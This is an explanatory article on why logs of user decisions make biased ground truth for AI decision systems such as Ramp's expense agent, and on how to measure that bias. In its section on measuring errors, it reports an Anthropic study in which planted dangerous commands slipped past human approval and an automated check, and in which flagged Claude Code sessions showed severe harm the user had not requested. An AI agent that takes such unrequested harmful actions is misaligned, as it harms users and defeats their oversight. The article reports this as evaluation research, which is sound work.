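# Golden datasets and user feedback as ground truth for AI decision systems

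## Golden datasets, user actions and the meaning of leniency

A golden dataset is a set of cases whose correct decisions people have settled by independent review. Developers build one to check software that decides individual cases, such as whether a company should pay an expense claim. It takes less work to use the decisions that the software's users already make every day as the right answers. This works if users decide correctly, or if their mistakes don't favor either approval or refusal. But approving is usually quicker than refusing and avoids an argument, so users can wrongly approve more often than they wrongly refuse, and a system tuned to match them can end up with the same bias.

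Ramp, an American company that sells payment cards and expense-management software to businesses, built a "policy agent" on a large language model (LLM). The agent compares each expense with the customer's written policy and returns one of three answers: approve, reject or needs review. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* (2025) reports that the agent was handling more than 65% of approvals inside Ramp without a person, and that finance teams frequently approved expenses that were reasonable but not fully in policy. Ramp's engineers wrote that if they had always treated the user's action as ground truth, the LLM "could have been too lenient". So Ramp's staff built several golden datasets and decided the correct answer for each case themselves, using only information in Ramp's own system.

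This is a company's account of its own product. Ramp does not say what share of claims finance teams wrongly approved, how large the golden datasets were, or whether anyone built a version on user actions and found that it went wrong. It claims only that this "could have" happened. ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), a software firm's summary of a later talk by Ramp, adds that the team did at first assume that user decisions were ground truth. The 2025 post describes finance teams as lenient, but according to ZenML, the talk described them as the people who later flagged other users' decisions as incorrect. Both accounts may be true, at different customers.

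Ramp claims in its marketing piece *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* that teams with the agent catch "7x more out-of-policy spend", but it gives neither a method nor a baseline. Even a sound version of that figure would not measure leniency alone, since a reviewer can also miss a violation by never opening the receipt. The Ramp case does show that leniency came up as a problem in a working product, and that the product's makers thought it worth staff time to get around.

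### Labels and where they come from

A *decision system* is software, here usually built on an LLM, that approves or refuses individual cases or refers them to a person. It need not make the final decision. *Checking spending against policy*, from Defra, the British environment department, describes a small trial system that reads expense claims, receipts and card payments and flags the ones that look wrong. A person reviews everything it flags and makes the decision.

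A *label* is the recorded answer for a case, which a developer uses to train or score a system. *Ground truth* is the set of labels that the developer treats as correct. The term came into machine learning from remote sensing, where it meant data that people gathered at the earth's surface to calibrate instruments overhead. It implied that someone had gone and looked. In machine learning, it usually no longer implies this, and labels count as ground truth because a developer uses them that way, whether or not they are right.

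A *user action* is what a log shows a person did with a case, such as approving it, rejecting it, overriding the system, accepting a suggestion or clicking. *User feedback* is broader and also includes explicit ratings and comments on a system's output. Ramp's product collects both actions and ratings. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, the activity feed for each expense includes reviewers' overrides and their thumbs up or down, along with the agent's recommendation and the policy text it relied on.

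A log of user actions doesn't record the reasons for them. Ramp's marketing page gives a made-up example in which three reviewers receive the same flight receipt with a seat upgrade. One approves it because he assumes that upgrades are in policy, another rejects it because she is unsure which rule applies, and the third approves it "just to clear the queue". The log then contains two approvals and a rejection, with nothing to show which of them reflect a judgement about the policy. A developer who uses the log as a set of labels treats all three as considered answers.

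In a *golden dataset*, unlike such a log, reviewers working independently of the users decide the answers. Their recorded decision for each case is a *golden label*. A golden label can still be wrong, because reviewers also misread receipts and may not know something that the employee's own manager knew.

The idea predates LLMs by decades. In medicine, a "gold standard" is the best test available under reasonable conditions, and doctors compare new tests against it. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have long used *test collections*, which consist of a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. Anyone can then score a new search method against the same judgements without recruiting users. According to *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, researchers do this because experiments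 on test collections have more statistical power and cost less than evaluations with users. Voorhees, in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, calls this the dominant method in her field, "despite fierce criticism from the start". "Gold" has another meaning in crowdsourcing, where companies pay many remote workers small sums for small tasks. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, define a gold question as a task whose correct answer the requester already knows, so that the requester can assess the workers directly. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, describe the same device as common in industry. A golden dataset of expense claims can be used to test people, as gold questions are, or software, as test collections are.

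### Why user actions are attractive labels

User actions need no separate labelling work, because people produce them while doing their jobs. According to ZenML, finance teams at large companies go through hundreds or thousands of receipts a day. No labelling project comes near that volume. User actions also stay current. If a company changes its travel rules in March, April's decisions may reflect the change, while a dataset from January will not. And they come from the people the system serves. If a finance team is content to pay for a seat upgrade, a software vendor has little standing to say the decision was wrong.

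Independent labels have none of these advantages. Ramp ran weekly sessions in which staff from product, engineering, design and other functions labelled expenses together. ZenML reports that some of them found the homework of 100 cases tedious and that not everyone finished it. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a guide that works through an imaginary receipt-checking system, assumes that many businesses have no good ground truth. It recommends having an early version of the system draft the answers and then asking domain experts to correct them. The guide assumes these experts have other jobs and can spare only a little time each week.

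The same difficulty arises outside finance. Willem Pienaar told MLOps Community that the lack of ground truth was one of his team's problems with an agent that diagnoses faults in running software. He said user feedback is one way to learn whether the agent found the real cause, "but sometimes the users don't know".

User feedback still has value, and Ramp's engineers recommend that every error a user flags become a candidate test case. But they warn that users "can be wrong, lazy, or both", and that the user's answer may need further review before it becomes the label.

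### False approvals, false refusals and leniency

If a case has only two possible outcomes, and we assume for now that somebody knows the correct one, a decision by a person or a system can turn out in four ways.

| | Actual decision: approve | Actual decision: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decision: approve** | Correct approval | False refusal |
| **Correct decision: refuse** | False approval | Correct refusal |

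A *false approval* is the approval of a case that should have been refused, and a *false refusal* is the reverse. An employee who is wrongly refused reimbursement for a legitimate dinner loses money and will probably complain. A false approval costs the company money instead, but only the employee who made the claim knows about it, and they have no reason to report it.

*Leniency* is a tendency to make more false approvals than the chosen standard allows. Two things about this definition are easy to miss.

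A high approval rate does not necessarily mean that a manager is lenient. A manager who approves 97% of claims makes no false approvals if the other 3% are the only ones that break the policy. The bottom row of the table shows the measure of leniency, which is the share of cases that were approved when they should have been refused. This share can't be calculated from a log of approvals and refusals alone, because the log doesn't record the correct decision for each case.

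Leniency also depends on the standard someone chooses to measure it against. Ramp's finance teams were approving expenses that Ramp calls reasonable. Those are false approvals under the written policy, but some of them may be what the company would want if anyone asked, and the policy may need fixing.

When Ramp's agent answers "needs review", it has neither approved nor refused, so the case belongs in no cell of the table until a person decides. The agent can therefore keep its false approvals low by referring many cases, and Ramp says that it leans conservative in this way when a policy or submission is ambiguous. However, OpenAI's guide counts needless reviews as a cost, alongside the mistakes that a system misses. Referral also makes labels collected from the log less reliable, because the final answer on a referred case, usually a hard one, comes from the same users who may be too lenient.

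### Three uses of labels

Developers use labels to train a model, choose between versions of a system, and report the system's accuracy. Errors in the labels affect each of these uses differently.

In training, the developer adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes labels as the basis for both training and testing supervised models, which learn from examples with answers attached. If the examples include many approvals of out-of-policy dinners, the model learns to approve such dinners. It is unclear how much this kind of training matters at Ramp. Ramp says that OpenAI, whose models power the agent, does not train on Ramp customers' data, but it also says that Ramp uses overrides and ratings to improve the system. When the product launched, Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense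 approvals, analytics* reported that whether people ignored, disagreed with or listened to an agent helped train it further. "Train" may be used loosely there to mean any kind of improvement.

Labels can shape a system even if its underlying model is never retrained. Developers still have to choose the model, the prompt (the written instructions that the model receives) and the information that goes with each case. They run the candidates on labelled cases and keep the one that scores best. They call such a test an "eval". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the usual reason for running evals, which is that they reveal changes in behaviour before those changes reach users. Ramp's warning about lenient users appears in its advice on evals, so its engineers probably had this use of labels in mind. According to ZenML, they began with five examples that the agent could not be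 allowed to fail and expanded from there. The tests caught changes that looked like improvements but were not, such as extra context that made the agent worse.

Lenient labels can lead to the wrong choice of system even when most of the labels are correct, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, of which 900 should be approved and 100 refused. Managers wrongly refuse 10 of the 900 and wrongly approve 60 of the 100, so 93% of their decisions are correct. We then score three systems, once against the managers' actions and once against golden labels, which we assume contain no mistakes. The score against the managers' actions is the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the system's decision matches the user's action.

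| System | Agreement with managers | Correct by golden labels | False approvals, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy perfectly | 93% | 100% | 0 |
| Copies the managers exactly | 100% | 93% | 60 |
| Approves everything | 95% | 90% | 100 |

When systems are scored against the managers' decisions, a program that approves every claim unread scores 95% and a perfect system scores 93%. The perfect system is marked wrong on the 70 claims where the managers made a mistake, while the program that approves everything is marked wrong only on the 50 they refused. Approving everything scores higher than deciding perfectly whenever managers approve more than half of the claims they should refuse, however rare those claims are.

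The errors are harmful because they mostly go in one direction. If managers had made mistakes at random, less than half the time and at the same rate on good and bad claims, the more accurate system would still be expected to score higher. Information retrieval researchers make a similar argument when critics object that people disagree about which documents are relevant. According to slides from NIST, the American standards institute, test collections exist to compare systems, and differences between judges matter only if they change the comparison. That defence is fair for search engines, where the disagreement may have no consistent slant. It does not work for labels whose errors are mostly approvals, because candidate prompts for an expense agent often differ in how strict they are.

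Label errors matter even more when the labels are used to report accuracy. According to the NIST slides, scores on test collections are relative, not absolute, but a customer who asks how often the agent is right wants an absolute number. Label errors can leave a ranking of systems intact, but any wrong label can change an absolute score. In the example, the system that copies the managers would report 100% accuracy while approving 60 of the 100 claims it should refuse. Any published accuracy figure, including Ramp's own "99%+", is open to the same doubt until the publisher says whose decisions it counted as correct.

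A developer who uses one log of user actions to train the model, evaluate it and report its accuracy has no number that could reveal the problem. The model learns to approve what users approve, the evals favour the version that best matches those approvals, and the reported accuracy is high. Ramp's customer dashboard includes "agent alignment", a measure of how often reviewers agree with the agent. When it drops, the agent may have got worse, or it may have started to object to things that reviewers approve with little scrutiny. A customer cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone.

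## Why users approve what they should refuse

Suppose Maya, a salesperson, claims $190 for a dinner with one client. Company policy allows $75 a head, and managers must send back anything above that. The claim is $40 over the limit for two people, so her manager, Tom, should refuse it, but he approves it. He could have done this for any of at least five reasons. He may also be right, if he knows something about the dinner that isn't on the claim form.

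### The effort of refusing

Approving usually takes one click. To refuse properly, Tom has to open the receipt, count the guests, find the rule, write a reason and look at the claim again when Maya resubmits it. If nearly every claim he sees is fine, approving can also become a habit, and he may click before reading anything.

Even a very small effort can change what people look at. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka et al., 2005) reports eye-tracking data from 29 students who used Google to answer ten questions. Only the first five or six results were typically visible without scrolling, and the students paid much less attention to anything lower down. Before clicking the top result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% and the fifth 9%. Clicking without looking further is sensible if the top result is plainly good,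 but a developer who then records the fifth result as "rejected" is usually wrong, because the user hadn't looked at it.

People also put in less effort when the reward is far off, and Tom may never get any reward for checking Maya's dinner. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid experienced loan officers in India to assess real loan applications, and collected 14,675 decisions. When the officers had to wait three months for their bonuses, measures of their screening effort fell by 5% to 14%. The quality of the loans they approved also fell, though by less.

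Neither study involved expense approvals, and research on medication alerts and on planted dangerous commands is closer to Tom's situation. Still, a developer can look for signs of low effort in a log that has timestamps. For example, Tom may have approved the claim in two seconds without opening the receipt, or cleared forty claims in a row on the last afternoon of the month. Low effort doesn't make an approval wrong, since a two-second approval of a familiar train fare is probably correct.

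### Kindness to the person refused

Tom has to work with Maya tomorrow, so he may be reluctant to refuse her request. Ramp's engineers call the influence of such relationships on finance teams' decisions "affinity bias." They give no figures for it, but economists have measured something similar in online marketplaces, where customers rate the people they have hired.

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and design. Employers gave each worker a public rating of up to five stars. For a time, the platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. Of the employers who privately answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave about four stars or more. The opposite mismatch was rare, as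 over 95% of those who answered "definitely yes" gave a public rating in the top band.

The paper models the choice with a simple condition. An employer who has had a bad experience hides it when

b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is what the employer gains by telling the truth, Δw is the pay the worker loses after a bad rating, and c is the fraction of that loss that the employer also bears, through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. For Tom, b is whatever satisfaction he gets from applying the policy correctly, which may be close to nothing. If so, even a small c is enough to make him approve.

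A change at the marketplace helps separate guilt from fear of retaliation. In March 2015, the platform announced that it would publish averages of the private ratings. It would update a worker's average only after five new ratings, so the worker couldn't tell who had given which. Private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of employers' written reviews changed little. Since workers couldn't identify a harsh rater, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. If so, hiding Tom's name from Maya might not make him any stricter.

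Kindness can also change what a label means over time. The share of workers on the platform who received a perfect rating rose from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end. Better work explains some of this, but employers also became more lenient. Those who described work as "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The paper's explanation is that once high ratings are normal, a middling one does more harm, so employers become less willing to give it. A manager who rarely refuses claims may become reluctant to refuse one for a similar reason, because the refusal will look like an accusation.

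These employers were mostly rating strangers, whereas Tom is Maya's boss, so research on staff appraisal is closer to his case. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments that compared ratings given for pay or promotion with ratings given for research or staff development. The total sample was 57,775. Ratings that affected someone's pay or job were about a third of a standard deviation higher. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations in real workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories. It was 0.40 when managers rated their subordinates and 0.09 when people rated their superiors. Results varied a lot across studies, and some of these comparisons rest on few studies, so the differences are more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

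Some people are also more lenient than others. *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort* describes a study in which 178 business students rated the other members of their groups on three projects. Their leniency was stable, and their scores on a questionnaire about discomfort with appraisals predicted it.

A developer could therefore check whether Tom approves claims from his own team but refuses similar ones from other teams, or whether he approves more than other managers do regardless of who submits the claim. His comments may also help. If he writes "Fine this time, but please watch the cap", the log records an approval even though he has noted that the claim broke the policy.

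### Who pays for a mistake

Tom would have a reason to approve even if he disliked Maya. He has to deal with her complaint if he refuses, whereas the company bears the $40 loss if he approves.

The loan experiment tested what happens when the person deciding doesn't bear the cost of a bad approval. One pay scheme gave officers a bonus for each loan they approved, however it turned out. Another gave them a modest reward only if the loan performed, and the strictest gave them more for good loans but charged a penalty for defaults. Officers with the volume bonus approved more loans, of lower average quality, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan size compared with the modest scheme. The strictest scheme raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, with only a small reduction in lending.

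The officers had little or no contact with borrowers, so kindness is unlikely to explain these results. Pay doesn't fully explain them either, because even officers with the volume bonus turned down some applications. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers cared about their careers or reputations. The experiment varied bonuses rather than complaints, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure how much an angry colleague matters.

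Officers with the volume bonus also inflated their internal risk ratings by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of loan quality. The ratings still predicted default, but a set of bad loans could look safer on paper than a comparable set approved by stricter officers. This is a problem for developers who hope to find wrong approvals by reading the reasons users enter. If Tom wants to approve the dinner and the software asks why, he will probably choose "business need".

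Unequal consequences for managers don't always favour approval. If the finance department audited every claim and charged managers for overspending, Tom might start refusing claims for legitimate dinners. If the approval rate fell when the company announced an audit and recovered afterwards, that would suggest managers were responding to the consequences for themselves, since the claims probably wouldn't have changed.

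### Following the recommendation

If the software recommends approving Maya's claim before Tom has looked at it, his approval partly reflects that recommendation, so it isn't an independent check.

In a second round of the Google study, Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped the top two results for some participants. Separate judges, who didn't see Google's order, decided which result was more relevant. On swapped pages where the better result came first, users clicked only the first result 15 times and only the second result once. Where the better result came second, they still clicked only the first result 10 times and only the second result 7 times. Both relevance and position affected people's choices. Joachims and colleagues attribute the effect of position to trust in the search engine, since people looked at the top two results about equally often. The samples were small, with usable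 eye recordings from only five people who saw swapped pages.

The same paper gives a reason not to treat agreement with a system as evidence that the system is right. One way to turn clicks into labels is to assume that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. A user who blindly clicked the first result every time would produce labels that matched the judges' preferences 62.4% of the time, because Google's order was already fairly good. Clicks were more informative when users skipped a higher result and clicked a lower one. In the first round, the preferences inferred from those clicks matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between the judges themselves. By analogy, a developer can probably learn more from Tom's refusal of a claim that the software recommended approving than from his approval of it.

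People partly follow AI advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each chose an investment portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI model, and could then revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios, and the typical person who revised made only about half of the recommended adjustment. Even so, a developer who used the final portfolios as a record of what employees wanted would conclude that those who received the aggressive advice had a greater appetite for risk.

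AI advice can also stop users from saying "I'm not sure", which for an expense claim might mean asking Maya who was at the dinner. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong. Offering people money for correct answers made them more likely to override the AI and improved their accuracy, but they were still less willing to suspend judgement than they were without advice.

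To measure this influence, a developer needs to know what people would have decided without the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two methods. One is to record each person's decision before they see the recommendation, then count how often they switch. The other is to compare people who see the advice with a group who don't. Suppose that 60% of managers refuse a claim like Maya's when they see no recommendation, but only 45% refuse it when the software recommends approval. The advice changed the decisions of 15% of managers, out of the 60% who would otherwise have refused, so the acceptance rate is 15/60, or 25%. The developer should calculate this rate separately for right and wrong advice, because people who follow right advice aren't making a mistake.

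An ordinary log contains neither the earlier decision nor the comparison group. It may still contain a clue to the software's influence if managers' decisions on similar claims change the same day the vendor changes the software's prompt. Experts who correct a model's draft labels can be influenced in the same way.

### Actions that mean something else

Sometimes the developer misreads the user's action, and the user hasn't made a mistake. A person tired of a shop's newsletter might press "spam" because it is quicker than finding the unsubscribe link. The newsletter isn't fraudulent and the person may have signed up for it, but the spam filter receives the same label as it would for a scam.

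A developer can't easily tell what a person meant from the button press alone. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) addresses messages that could reasonably count as either spam or good mail, and reports that users often disagree about them, which makes filters harder to train and evaluate. The most reliable of the four detection methods it compares learned from email campaigns whose messages users had labelled differently. A developer can find that disagreement in a log, but it could as easily reflect different tastes as different uses of the button.

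Search clicks are similarly ambiguous. Joachims and colleagues showed some users Google's results in reverse order, then looked at clicks on the top five positions. Judges had ranked the results by relevance, with higher numbers for less relevant results. The clicked results had an average rank of 3.27 for these users, compared with 2.67 for users who saw the normal or swapped order. People clicked on worse results when the choices were worse. A click therefore meant roughly "the best of what I looked at", and a developer who read it as "this is relevant" would overrate the results of a bad search engine.

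Ramp gives the example of a golf receipt attached to the wrong transaction. A manager who rejects that claim may only want the right receipt, so the developer shouldn't use the rejection as a label against golf expenses. An approval can also mislead, for example if Tom approves Maya's dinner so that the card bill gets paid and asks her to repay the extra $40 later. A quick resubmission or a repayment would show what happened, if the developer links those records to the original decision.

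### When the user is right

Now suppose a second client joined the dinner and Maya forgot to list him. The limit for three people at $75 each is $225, so her $190 claim is within policy. Tom knows about the second client because he was copied on the invitation, and he correctly approves the claim.

A reviewer who sees only the claim form would refuse the claim or ask for more information. This can easily happen with golden datasets like Ramp's, whose reviewers use only what is in the company's system. In the log, Tom's informed approval may look the same as one given out of kindness or laziness, because he took two seconds, knows Maya well, and left no comment.

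When a user approves something that the golden label marks as a refusal, developers therefore have reason to ask what the user knew before counting an error. If they count every such approval as leniency, they will overestimate how lenient users are. They have to decide separately what the correct label should be when the software couldn't have known about the second client.

### Three kinds of label error

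A developer needs to know how the wrong approvals are distributed, because this determines whether collecting more labels will help.

Some errors are random, such as when Tom means to refuse Maya's claim but taps the wrong button on his phone. Suppose this happens on 10% of all claims, good or bad. He could by bad luck approve several out of ten claims like Maya's, but out of 10,000 he will approve about 1,000 and refuse about 9,000, so the more common answer is the right one.

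Random errors in fewer than half the labels don't reverse the expected ranking of systems, but they do narrow the gaps between them. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, and a system that either approves or refuses is correct on a fraction A of the cases, its expected agreement with the labels is

e + (1 − 2e) × A

The system agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. When 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 90% and a system that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. More data doesn't fix this, and the perfect system will still score about 90%.

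Other errors depend on the correct answer. Kindness, saved effort and fear of complaints all push Tom towards approving. This does no harm when the claim is good, so the errors are mostly approvals of claims he should refuse. The marketplace ratings are skewed in the same way, with many hidden bad experiences and almost no hidden good ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, managers approved 60 of the 100 they should have refused. If that rate applies to dinners like Maya's, they will approve about six out of ten, or about 6,000 out of 10,000, and the larger log will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. If they approved only 30% of these dinners, the majority decision would be right, but the bias towards approval would remain however many claims the developer collected.

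A developer who knew the error rates could correct the overall count. Let q be the share of claims that managers approve, a the share of bad claims that they wrongly approve, and r the share of good claims that they wrongly refuse. The share of claims that really deserve approval is then

(q − a) / (1 − r − a)

In the earlier example, q is 95%, a is 60% and r is about 1.1%, so the formula gives the true figure of 90%. The values of a and r have to come from a source other than the log, and the formula doesn't identify which approvals were wrong.

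Errors can also depend on details of the case, such as the amount, the person asking or the time of day. Tom might approve Maya's dinner because it is only $40 over the limit, but refuse one that is $400 over. Suppose managers review 100 dinners that break the policy. Eighty are far over the limit, and managers approve 8 of them. Twenty are slightly over, and managers approve 18. The overall rate of false approval is 26%, but it is 10% for the large overspends and 90% for small ones like Maya's. A correction based on the overall rate would be too strong for the large overspends and much too weak for the small ones. A model trained on these decisions could learn that the limit is about $95 a head, and training it on more of them would make it learn that wrong limit more precisely.

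Managers may also see the software's recommendation when they review a case. If the software often misreads receipts in foreign currencies and managers tend to follow its recommendations, their labels will be wrong on the same receipts, and collecting more labels from them won't reveal the fault. The developer needs correct answers from people who haven't seen the recommendation, for a sample with enough foreign receipts and small overspends to measure the error rate for each separately.

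## Measuring how often user actions are wrong

Anthropic's Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs commands on the user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks for permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click without reading. It may be right, but a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 99% of the commands were safe, for example, users who approved only 97% must have refused some safe ones.

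Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they are willing to say no to it. This makes it more plausible that users approve commands without paying attention, but it doesn't show how often they do. The plans may also be worse than the commands, and rejecting a plan may be a normal way of asking for a different one.

To measure how often user actions are wrong, someone has to establish the correct answer for at least some cases without relying on what the user did. A developer can plant cases with known answers, have reviewers check a sample of past actions, or ask a second person to make the same decision without seeing the first person's answer.

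### Planted cases

The developer writes a case whose correct answer is beyond dispute, puts it among the real ones and records what the user does. For Tom, this might be a claim for a $190 dinner with one client, submitted by an employee who knows about the test. The developer has to make sure a wrong approval does no damage, here by stopping the payment. The developer should also delete the case from the log afterwards. The share of planted bad cases that users approve is their false approval rate for cases of that kind.

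Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's own automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the check allowed. Another 137 were stopped by both, and 110 by neither.

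| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If a developer had scored the check using the testers' actions as ground truth, it would have matched those actions on 247 of the 1,053 commands (23%). A program that approves every command would have matched them on 910 (86%).

Testers' refusal rate for the dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habit would explain the fall, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when in a session to run the test, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

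The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have cared less about a dangerous command. But knowing that someone was evaluating them probably made them more careful. The refusal rate among programmers at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check, and it published the study to explain why it was turning the check on by default.

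All the commands planted in the study were dangerous, so the comparison covers false approvals but not false refusals. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Willison (2026) accepts in a post on his blog, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

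Even if users approve 86% of dangerous prompts, the share of approvals in Claude Code's log that are wrong may be far smaller. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the logged approvals would then be wrong, so the log would be about 99.9% accurate. It would still be almost worthless for teaching software to recognise a dangerous command.

#### Making planted cases realistic

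Many airports routinely plant cases by having software add a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's belongings. The software then records whether the security officer spots it. European rules require officers at many airports to retrain if they miss too many. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one airport spotted 88% of the planted threats. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but looking for threats is their whole job and they know to expect fakes.

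Some of the fakes are also unconvincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the doctored images. About 34% of them had a visible flaw or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. They conclude that officers probably catch fewer real threats than the 88% suggests.

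A planted expense claim could similarly make Tom look too strict. If it comes from an invented employee, he has no colleague to be kind to and may refuse a claim he would have approved for Maya, so the test needs a real employee's help.

Planting many cases can change how people behave. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and airports add fake threats partly to make threats less rare. This helps security, but it means the officers work under different conditions from officers who almost never see a weapon. A developer who wants to know how managers normally behave should plant few cases and spread them over many managers. One planted claim per manager can give an error rate for the company, though it reveals little about Tom.

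The result also depends on how hard the planted cases are. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses tests for firearms examiners, who judge whether two bullets came from the same gun. Error rates on the main commercial tests are usually 1% or less. The president of the company that sells them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. In a 2023 test, about 280 examiners compared four bullets with a sample from a gun that had fired none of them. One bullet came from a different type of gun, and only one examiner wrongly matched it to the sample. On the three harder bullets, 19% of answers were false matches.

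Nearly half of the answers on those three bullets were "inconclusive". Excluding them raises the false-match rate to 37%. Tom can also give an inconclusive answer by sending a claim back with a question, and the developer should decide how to count that before the test begins. Scurich and Albright want tests to include a range of difficulties and to score every answer. For expense claims, a developer could plant dinners that are $5, $40 and $400 over the limit and report the error rate for each amount.

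Planting cases in a live process avoids the artificial setting, but it can be expensive and usually produces few cases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) that it applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of invented people. The federal marketplace approved all four applicants for 2024, including some who sent none of the documents it had asked for. Of 20 invented applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September, at a cost to the government of over $10,000 a month. GAO says the results are illustrative and can't be generalised to real enrollees, so they show that a false application can get through but not how many have.

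### Reviewing past actions

The second method uses a random sample of real cases from the log. The developer gives reviewers everything on record about each case, preferably leaving out the user's decision. The reviewers decide each case under written criteria, and the developer compares their answers with what users did. This takes expert time, and the reviewers know only what somebody wrote down. If Maya's second client appears nowhere in the file, they will count Tom's correct approval as a mistake.

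The sample has to include refusals. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, managers approved 950, of which 60 were wrong, and refused 50, of which 40 were correct. They therefore approved 60 of the 100 bad claims. A review of approvals alone would find only that about 6% were wrong, which sounds tolerable. Since refusals are rare, it makes sense to sample a larger share of them and then weight the results back to the true proportions.

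The error rate in a sample chosen for looking suspicious can be very different from the overall rate. Anthropic used a model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These two rates may differ partly because people who turned on the automated check were doing different work.

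#### Medication alerts

Hospital researchers have carried out many reviews of this kind. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the dose looks too high. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Overriding is a little like approving a claim that the software has flagged, because both mean going ahead despite a warning.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. They judged 338 of them (68.2%) appropriate. Some of the other 158 involved drug combinations that could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the proportion may differ among other prescribers.

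The software asked prescribers why they were overriding the alert, but their answers often didn't match what they did next. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber chose "will monitor as recommended", yet the patients' records showed that prescribers had done the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%) of these cases. In another 80 cases, the prescriber chose "other" and left the explanation blank. Reviewers found a potential reason in the notes for 70 of them. A developer who kept only the overrides with a specific reason would have discarded many defensible decisions.

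Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about patients with poor kidney function in the same group of practices over the same three years. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and only 29.4% of the 289 overrides reviewed were appropriate. The error rate for one kind of alert would have been a very bad estimate for the other.

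Cho and colleagues also compared prescribers who overrode alerts often with those who did so less often. The frequent overriders overrode 95.0% of their kidney alerts and the others 78.9%, but similar shares of those overrides were appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%). A prescriber's override rate was therefore little help in judging whether a particular override was right. If Tom approves more claims than other managers, that may be a reason to review his decisions, but it doesn't show whether they are worse.

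*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies and found wide variation across hospitals. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. One study of dose alerts also checked patient outcomes, and found 1.3 harmful drug events per 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 per 100 inappropriate ones. This is some evidence that the reviewers could tell safer overrides from riskier ones. However, Poly and colleagues warn that the accuracy of these reviews depends completely on what the patients' charts contain.

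### When the log misrecords what people did

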